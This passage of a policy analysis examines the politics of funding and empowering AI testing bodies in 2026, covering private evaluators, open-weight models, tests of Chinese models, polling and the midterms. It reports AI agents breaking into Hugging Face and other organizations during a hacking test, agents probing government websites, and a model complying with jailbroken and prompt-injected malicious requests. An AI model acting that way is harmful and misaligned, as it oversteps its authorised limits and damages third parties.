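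Evaluators embedded in a company could fill a gap that public bodies have struggled to fill, because they could see things that a government tester may never see. One example is the internal test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone working in the building might have noticed the break-in earlier.

But the developers keep control of the arrangement. AP quotes Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asking what role government testing plays if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. Officials defending $10 million for the federal center now face the same question from appropriators. The companies' use of outside auditors is a convenient reason to leave the budget unchanged, although nobody has publicly given that reason yet.

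The nuclear industry's experience suggests that private inspection works much better when a public agency can close plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, found that it raised standards considerably, partly because every operator knew that another accident could ruin them all. But the institute had trouble with companies that ignored it. Its inspectors criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 after finding operators asleep in the control room.

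Lehane compared cooperation among AI developers to airlines working together on safety. The comparison is limited as a precedent because airlines share safety data under a federal agency that can ground their aircraft, and AI developers have no such agency over them.

OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act would both connect private evaluators to the government. Under the blueprint, the federal center would set standards for the evaluators, certify them and receive their findings. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license them. Private evaluation would give a public body more work and more information. The accord has no comparable connection. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord left open the possibility of regulation, so it need not be a permanent substitute. Until Congress acts, however,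 the accord helps the administration argue that the matter is under control.

Amodei's proposal that developers slow down together may help the case for a regulator more than his other ideas do. If three developers agree to delay their next models, a fourth can overtake them, and the three may face an antitrust case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks by mid-September, and Lehane said they needed no exemption from antitrust law. Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of a request for one. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about dangers such as loss of control and cyberattack, but sharing information is very different from agreeing on a pace of development. A federal rule would slow every American developer at once, and none would have to trust the others.

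### Chipmakers, banks and power companies

Nvidia makes money when developers train and run more models, so any rule that slows developers down threatens its sales. Huang's remark about market forces came three days after Amodei's essay. In July he had published a letter in which 25 companies and other organizations, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. The News' *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. All three sell access to closed models, while Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open one.

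Nvidia's main dispute with the government is over exports, not testing. Huang lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. In its blueprint, OpenAI instead asks for stronger export controls and fewer loopholes.

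This matters for the testing center because the center belongs to the same department. A commerce secretary who wants to keep a chipmaker happy won't necessarily harm the center, but he has a larger and richer constituency than the center to consider. Nvidia is also close to the president. When Huang resigned in November over a security scandal, Trump pressed the company's board to take him back, and it did. The scandal has since given both parties a reason to tighten controls on chip exports, so Nvidia's influence may have peaked.

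Banks, power companies and hospitals have the opposite interest. They are obvious targets for AI-enabled attacks and have little control over the models that make such attacks easier. They employ more people than the frontier developers and have well-established lobbies. If they backed a strong federal tester, its political position would be much more secure than it is now. But the major donors the press has named for the two election networks come from technology and technology investment, and the fights over the center's budget have mostly involved AI companies and advocacy groups.

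One reason is that these businesses can get help elsewhere. The June order put the Treasury, which banks already know well, in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws. Banks want to hear about flaws and receive patches, and they have little interest in which office tested the model that found them.

Banks are also wary of new duties for themselves. In May 2025 five banking associations asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to withdraw a rule that makes listed companies disclose serious cyberattacks within four business days of judging them serious. They argued that early disclosure could help the attackers. Banks should find it easier to support a law that puts duties only on AI developers, because the developers would bear the cost and the banks would get much of the benefit.

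## Open-weight models and the limits of a regulator's reach

Testing agreements, export restrictions and safety laws all work through a company that controls access to its model. The company can admit testers, delay a release, block a customer or switch the model off. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves, anyone with the right hardware can run and alter a copy. The developer can't control those copies, so regulators can't control them through the developer.

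### After the download

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists what the developer of a closed model can do if it proves dangerous: watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. None of this works on a copy running on somebody else's machine. The main protection left is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which users can often undo. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries. If the hackers ran their own copies, a regulator could not have stopped them with an order to DeepSeek.

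The developer may also be abroad. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). The EU can fine a foreign company that wants European customers, but a company with no sales or assets to lose in Europe can ignore the fine, and Europeans can still download its model.

The largest open models need expensive chips, which most users rent from cloud companies. Lawmakers could still put duties on those companies, on the websites that distribute models, or on businesses that build products with the models. These rules would affect most ordinary use, but probably not a determined attacker with his own servers.

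Open weights also let a testing body evaluate a model without the developer's consent. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US center CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. By contrast, the British institute could not test Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic did not provide it.

### How far open models lag

The usual measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is how many months earlier a closed model reached the same level. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, collects its estimates of this gap.

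| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, during 2025 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on this index, a score Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, but the error range for K2.6 alone spans about 11 points, so a difference of one month means little.

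UK AISI measured only GLM-5.2's hacking ability, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. The simulated networks also lack active defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-protected company.

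These figures do not show a steady trend toward parity. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind because of tighter American rules on renting chips and new defenses against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Earlier forecasts about Chinese AI have often been too pessimistic.

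### Paying for six months

Suppose a closed developer spends $20 million on safeguards that keep its model from helping hackers, and six months later a rival releases a free open-weight model with the same capabilities and no safeguards. The first developer can complain that its money bought six months of safety, while its rival spent nothing. Before 1935, the Interstate Commerce Commission regulated railroads but not trucking, and the railroads had a similar complaint.

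The complaint is reasonable, but six months can give software companies valuable time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. They may not have long to finish, though. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

Progress in open models also depends partly on closed ones. A joint investigation by two House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Several Chinese developers deny this. If the committees are right, delaying a closed model or protecting it from distillation also delays its open imitators, so the rule improves safety more than the developer admits.

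A regulator's case for requiring safeguards is strongest for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. Once anyone can download a model with a given ability for free, requiring one company to restrict that ability mostly adds to the company's costs.

### Who defends open release

Supporters of open release want it for different reasons. Researchers need weights to study how models work, and start-ups need models that they can adapt and run cheaply. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Mistral built its reputation by publishing its own models. Meta supports open release only some of the time, as it has published many models but kept Muse Spark closed.

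Chinese developers have little influence in Congress, but the American users of their models have more. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens, went to open models, most of them Chinese. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, told the House investigators that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. OpenRouter's customers probably favor cheap models more than most AI users do, but its figures leave out companies that run open models on their own machines.

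The coalition helped defeat California's SB 1047, and Mistral led the fight against the EU's model rules. Inside the Trump administration, its allies stopped several restrictions in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they blocked all of these:

- putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have required a license to deal with them;
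- an official security warning against Chinese models;
- an order making American companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches;
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting "the government to eliminate their open-source competition." An unnamed source told Axios that every few months those developers or their allies bring the administration a plan to ban open models. The accusation is less convincing for OpenAI, which has published an open model, gpt-oss. But a ban would help closed developers commercially, so regulators who want those developers' support should expect the accusation.

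The coalition also has a safety argument. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied that this argument is overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos has the better argument about the most dangerous abilities, but for weaker models the benefits to defenders and researchers probably matter more.

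### Exemptions in Europe and America

The EU AI Act excuses developers of free, open models from keeping most of the technical documentation it otherwise requires if they publish the weights and basic information about the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

Hugging Face, GitHub and several other groups campaigned in 2023 for the EU AI Act to treat open-source work more lightly. The open-source exemption gave universities and small developers less reason to join the large companies in opposing the Act. It did little to weaken safety, because developers of models with systemic risk still have their full duties.

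The Act's computing threshold may exclude more models than the exemption does. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk and about 6% of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 took fewer. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but California would have to change its law to cover one.

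The sponsors of California's SB 1047 limited the duty to shut a model down to copies that the developer controlled, but this did not satisfy the bill's opponents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no general exemption for open models. They mainly require disclosure, which is as easy for open developers as for closed ones. Most open developers also fall below the laws' high thresholds, so they have no reason to oppose them.

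The White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 is the most generous to open models. It explicitly says that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Export law also generally excludes published information. The Commerce Department used export law against Mythos 5, but could hardly have done so if Anthropic had published the weights.

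This exemption let the administration avoid a fight with Nvidia and with Sacks's allies, but it gave closed developers a stronger grievance. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, said that the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost." The harm is limited while testing remains voluntary. If Congress made testing compulsory and kept the exemption, a developer could avoid later restrictions by publishing its model.

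### The tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

Open models have also given the US center some of its best publicity. In September 2025 CAISI, as the center was then called, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An agent based on that DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it was working with.

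In December, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It was heavily censored in Chinese but much less in English. It also had few users. A month after release, it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability *a* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each task. A model's chance of success at a task is 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)), so it has a 50% chance when the task's difficulty equals its ability.

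The center measures ability on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The center concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

The latest test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

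### Objections to the method

The measured gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. V4 came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all the science and mathematics tests. Most of its deficit came from three other tests, which covered hacking, abstract puzzles and translating software between programming languages. The programming-language test is private, so outsiders cannot check it, and the center estimated V4's hacking score from only part of the hacking test.

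In the center's defense, it chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That supports the center's estimate of eight months over DeepSeek's estimate of two. The K3 result is less certain because its overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

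In the safeguard tests for the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models had their developers' extra filters switched on, while GLM ran on the center's own servers without any filters that Z.ai might use. The comparison is fair for a company that plans to download GLM, but it may exaggerate the risk for a customer who uses GLM through a service with filters.

Cost comparisons depend heavily on the American model chosen. In 2025 the center reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one. In 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Publishing the second result is a good sign for the center's independence, since the commerce secretary had used the first report to announce that "American AI dominates." But GPT-5.4 mini is itself cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with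 V4, though V4 achieved less.

### Supporters concerned about China

These reports gave the center something to offer people who had little interest in AI safety. The leaders of the House Select Committee on China, one from each party, had asked it to assess Chinese models and help companies prevent theft before it was renamed in June 2025. President Trump then directed it, in his AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The center began under Biden, but Republicans now wanted it to do this work.

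James Q. Wilson's scheme helps to explain why this support came easily. A bad result for a Chinese model hurts a company with no voters and few allies in Congress, whereas an American company can complain to the White House.

The work also protected a little of the center's freedom to publish. After officials told it in June 2026 to stop releasing assessments, it still published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 report was officially about a Chinese model, but it also gave results for American models as comparisons. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of writing software attacks, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

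### The CHINA FIREWALL Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the CHINA FIREWALL Act on October 1, 2026. MeriTalk reports that it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the ban as covering all Chinese AI models.

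Earlier bills were narrower. U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) concerned one company, and a bill described in MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies* would have allowed exceptions. A Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek off federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. On November 20, the chairmen of the two House committees recommended extending the ban to federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Their investigation of three companies did not establish that Chinese models had caused an attack or a leak at any of them.

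A general ban could violate the constitutional protection of speech, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. A ban on government purchases would partly avoid this problem, but it would still be hard to enforce because a Chinese model can be hidden inside an American product. Anysphere, for example, built its coding model on Kimi K2.5. Agencies would need to know what their software contains, and the chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials" to list the models inside a product.

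A ban based on nationality could help or hurt the center. Somebody would have to work out where a disguised model came from, and the center has relevant skills. But the ban would not require anyone to show that a model is dangerous, so Congress could decide that testing banned models is a waste of money. Chan and another analyst preferred procurement rules together with published findings about risks, which would give the center more to do.

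### Less control, more demand for tests

Open release weakens a regulator whose main power is to block models, because the regulator can only act before publication. Open release probably helps a testing body, which can get the model without permission and tell companies whether it is safe to use. The House report also recommends public computing and shared evaluation facilities for American open-weight developers, which suggests that the open-release coalition might support a public tester even while it opposes a regulator that can block releases.

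So far this demand has brought the center attention but not a larger appropriation. It may also pull the center toward Chinese models, even though the most dangerous abilities still appear first in closed American ones. A tester that looked only at Chinese models would learn about those abilities months late.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that tests showing China behind will make American regulation easier to defend, even though a country with a lead should be able to accept some delay. She found that people in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough, and argues that "get ahead first" could become a permanent objection to slowing down. The center can't make politicians agree on how large a lead is safe, even if it measures the gap.

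Chinese government decisions could also reduce demand for the tests. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled technologies, including AI models, and required companies to register such exports immediately (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)). The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba has since released its newest Qwen model without the weights. If other Chinese developers do the same, fewer dangerous models will circulate freely, but the center will again have to test through services that the developers control.

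## The public as a constituency

Large majorities of Americans and Britons say in polls that they want their governments to control AI. But people can agree with a policy without caring much about it, or care about it without letting it decide their vote. People who only agree that AI should be regulated give a safety regulator little protection.

### Agreeing, caring and voting

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed American adults about AI in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% called the pace of development "too fast," 27% "about right"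 and 8% "too slow." About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast." In one British survey, 89% wanted an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers.

None of these questions included a trade-off. When Gallup included one in 2025, 80% of Americans still wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But slower development is little sacrifice for people who already think AI is moving too fast. In AP-NORC's survey, only about half said promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

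Support can fall much further when people would have to pay for a policy. In 2018 AP-NORC found that more than half of Americans would accept an extra $1 a month on their electricity bills to fight climate change, but fewer than three in ten would accept $10. AI testing would cost far less. Even the $84 million a year in IFP's fullest estimate for the US federal center comes to about 25 cents per American. Opponents are more likely to say that regulation will destroy jobs or let China get ahead, and these polls don't show how much support would survive such a campaign.

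In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a British trial to measure whether people would act on their concern about AI. It had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and compared how willing they were to do something about each. Environmental damage scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The index seems to be relative, so the last figure does not mean that only 14% cared about extinction. By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, but they had just read about the harms, which most voters never do.

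AI ranks low when pollsters make people choose between issues. AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults from October 8 to 12, 2026. Lowering the cost of living was among the highest priorities for 80% of registered voters, and ending the war with Iran for 68%, according to Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities*. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that AI came well behind the economy. In an NBC poll the same month, 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

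A small testing body can survive a low ranking because it needs only a few million dollars and a few committed members of Congress. A regulator that imposes costs on powerful companies needs much more.

### The November 2026 midterms

| | October 2026 | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| House | 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats | At least 259 Democrats, 173 Republicans |
| Senate | 53 Republicans, 47 Democrats | 56 Democrats, 44 Republicans |
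| Governors | 24 Democrats | 30 Democrats |

The October figures for Congress come from NPR's *A new poll shows what voters are thinking* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine in the Senate. Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026) notes that they can now bargain over spending, hold investigations and block nominees. These powers could help a testing center whose budget and staff depend on an unfriendly administration.

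The most widely quoted evidence that AI influenced the result is NBC's exit poll. According to IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But Reason describes the question as being about "AI data centers," as does CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports similar results. That wording is probably closer to what voters saw. If it is, voters who worried only about dangerous models had no obvious way to say so. The pollsters also didn't ask whether voters wanted a new law or who should test AI models.

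Voters could call as many issues "major" as they liked. About nine in ten called government corruption a major issue, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026), so 56% is fairly low. About a quarter called AI data centers "crucial," and Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* concludes that the issue was not particularly motivating. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

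Still, the issue had grown fast. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) could find no exit poll that showed whether data centers had affected anyone's vote. In November 2026, voters approved restrictions on data centers in 44 of the 45 local referendums that had finished counting. CBS had found earlier in the year that more people expected data centers to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, so many of these voters probably knew that they were giving up money. Support for AI regulation has not yet been tested by a similar trade-off.

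### Electricity bills and dangerous models

Voters worry most that data centers will raise electricity prices, as Reason notes. Local opponents also complain about noise, falling property values and water use, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Opponents could get everything they asked for without anyone testing an AI model. A state could deal with most of their complaints through zoning and by making developers pay the full cost of their power, which Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has proposed. OpenAI published new commitments to the communities around its data centers in the week of the election.

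The two concerns overlap. CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good, a majority of voters, tend to oppose a data center in their community. That general distrust might help a regulator, but it could just as easily lead to a tax on data centers or a law against layoffs.

An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos distinguished between the fears more clearly. The first two columns of the table come from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

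| Possible result of AI's growth | Adults who see a high risk | Does the US center test for it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Yes |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | No |
| People lose the ability to decide things without AI | 62% | No |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% | No |
| Humans go extinct | 33% | Only for some possible causes, such as biological weapons |

Hacking is the most common fear, shared by majorities in every partisan and age group, and it is also the risk that government testers know best. A campaign for the center's budget could therefore appeal to a fear voters already have. Job losses are a more personal worry for most people, but a testing body can do nothing about them.

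### Leicht's argument and the events of 2026

In early 2025, after the Paris summit, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that public approval gave AI safety advocates almost no leverage. People supported safety rules in polls, but AI safety was not among the issues they cared about most. Opponents could connect their position to things voters did care about, such as economic growth, less bureaucracy and American power.

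Leicht thought there were two other ways to influence Congress. A party can adopt a cause and enact it when it next wins, or members of both parties can quietly agree on something cheap that nobody wants to fight over, which he calls "Secret Congress." He thought neither would work for AI safety, because Republicans associated it with Democrats closely enough to punish it and Democrats did not care enough about it to defend it.

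He was right about voters' priorities, and the 2026 polls still support his view. But the AI industry has lost some of the popular causes he thought would help it. Voters now connect AI with high prices as well as growth, and fewer than half rate competition with China as highly important.

He did not expect the Democrats to make AI safety a priority in 2026, which was too pessimistic. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an article by the journalist Casey Newton, quotes Representative Greg Casar, the leader of the House progressives, calling the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake." However, the Democrats campaigned more on data centers than on frontier models, and few Americans in AP-NORC's September survey thought either party was better at handling AI.

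The bill to codify the US center has met mostly with quiet agreement, but even an unopposed bill can expire if Congress doesn't make time for it.

Leicht also advised safety advocates not to join campaigns against data centers, since they would take the blame for their allies' worst ideas. Those campaigns won almost every local referendum, so advocates who followed the advice would not have been on the winning side. But Newton notes that companies can move data centers to other states or countries, so restricting them is a poor way to regulate frontier developers. Advocates who joined the campaigns might have gained allies who wanted a different law than they did.

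### After the break-in at Hugging Face

An accident gives legislators a specific failure to investigate and makes it harder for opponents to call a risk imaginary. This helps supporters of regulation most if someone has already drafted a bill, because public attention may fade before anyone can write one.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins at three other organizations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the Hugging Face attack. In September OpenAI said its agents had also probed US government websites.

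| When | What governments and legislators did | What a public body gained |
|---|---|---|
| July | House members introduced the FRONTIER Act | Nothing yet; the bill has not passed |
| August to November | The European AI Office questioned developers about security and incidents | Its first use of existing powers |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI | Nothing |
| September | The White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord | Nothing |
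| October | US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents | A small advisory role |
| October | Britain promised UK AISI £120 million and asked it to study containment | Money and a new task |
| November | Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler proposed mandatory NSA reviews | Nothing yet; the bill has not passed |

The break-in did not cause all of this. Obernolte and Trahan had released their first draft in June, before it happened. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies that autumn, but Axios reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

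Britain responded by promising its testing institute more money, because ministers already valued the institute and could act without waiting for Parliament to take the lead. The European AI Office could send questions because it already had the power to do so. The US center needed money from Congress and permission from the White House to publish, and it got neither.

The accident was also mild for the public, since its victims were organizations and no voter lost electricity, savings or medical care. Leicht had compared AI with nuclear power, which lost much of its political support after Three Mile Island. He warned that AI might do well until it went "really badly," without a smaller accident first as a warning. The smaller accident came in the summer of 2026, but Congress passed no frontier AI law in the rest of the year.

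It is hard to say how much the incidents changed public opinion, because AP-NORC took its survey after the first disclosures and one survey cannot show a change. By early December, the main AI hearings on Congress's schedule were about Nvidia and the scandal surrounding its chief executive.

### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 Anthony Downs described how Americans gain and lose interest in a public problem. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

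1. Experts know about the problem, but most people do not.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people expect the government to solve the problem quickly.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, and that some groups benefit from the present situation.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but agencies created during the alarm usually continue to work on it.

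Downs thought that public attention fades mainly from problems that do not harm most people directly. Dangerous models have not directly harmed most people so far, but electricity prices affect them through a bill every month. Anger about data centers may therefore last much longer than concern about escaped agents.

The United States seems to have been in the second stage in the autumn of 2026. Polls cited by PBS showed opposition to data centers rising from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer. The third stage will probably start when Democrats have to choose between particular bills. Newsroom America reports that Shakeel Hashim of Transformer expects a law on frontier models in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it. Time warned against expecting sweeping federal regulation soon, and the Washington Post expected Democrats to begin with investigations, according to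 IBTimes Australia. Investigations can keep the public interested but could also use up the months when a law is easiest to pass. Newton cites social media, which angered the public after 2016 but led to no meaningful regulation from Congress.

Several signs would suggest that interest is fading:

- Fewer people mention AI when pollsters ask an open question about the most important issue, as The Economist/YouGov (2026) did with 1,381 registered voters in October.
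- The next serious incident gets fewer hearings and less news coverage than the break-in at Hugging Face.
- Sponsors wait many months to reintroduce the bills that expire in January 2027.
- Congress leaves the US center's appropriation at $10 million for another year.

A fall in the share of people who want regulation would be a late sign of fading public interest, because people can keep agreeing with a policy long after they have stopped thinking about it.

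### Who could act between crises

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that organizations that lobby for diffuse benefits often exist for some other reason. A union formed to bargain over wages, for example, can also use some of its staff to lobby on AI.

American unions have supported regulators a few times. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, joined the AI Safety Institute's consortium in 2024, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. But unions care most about jobs, pay and surveillance at work, so they would probably do more to support an agency that inspected workplaces than one that tests whether models can help make biological weapons.

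Parents' groups look more promising. In December 2025 more than 150 parents asked Governor Hochul to sign New York's RAISE Act without weakening it. Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, sponsored a California bill whose first version would have created a state board to set standards for children's AI products. Legislators removed the board, and Newsom vetoed the bill. A campaign in Britain was more successful. The father of Molly Russell, a teenager who died after Instagram showed her harmful material, helped win the Online Safety Act. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but Parliament kept it, and the government has since strengthened it. Support for child safety evidently lasts, though a regulator would have to show parents that testing frontier models protects children too.

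Churches have done less for any particular agency. Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in December 2023, but no large church appears to have campaigned for the American or British testing body. Churches have many members and meet every week, so they could reach people who never read about AI policy. The White House may see religious groups as a constituency worth having, since it has told its Super Intelligence Force to deal with them.

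Safety organizations have the best record of supporting regulators, but they have the fewest members. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners asked Congress to increase funding for the US center, and Pour Demain pressed the EU for stricter enforcement. In Britain, a three-person team at ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred members of Parliament from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. But PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. In the same period, a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures.

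More than 800 local groups in 49 states oppose data centers. No other part of the public is as well organized on anything to do with AI, but these groups deal with county boards and power companies and have little reason to follow a testing center's budget.

Some business leaders have also begun to ask for a regulator. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business group, published a roadmap in November that would require incident reports and let the government stop the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe.

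The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus could keep some members of Congress interested between crises. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, and it started with more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails or is compromised. But it is a voluntary group, without the authority that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had over the agency it protected. Unlike a committee, it cannot send a bill to the floor or compel a witness to appear.

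Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI because it might take work from them. The caucus doesn't threaten any committee's jurisdiction, which probably made it easier to create. By early December it had not acted on behalf of any regulator, but its members could start by asking appropriators to give the US center the $27 million in the president's budget request.
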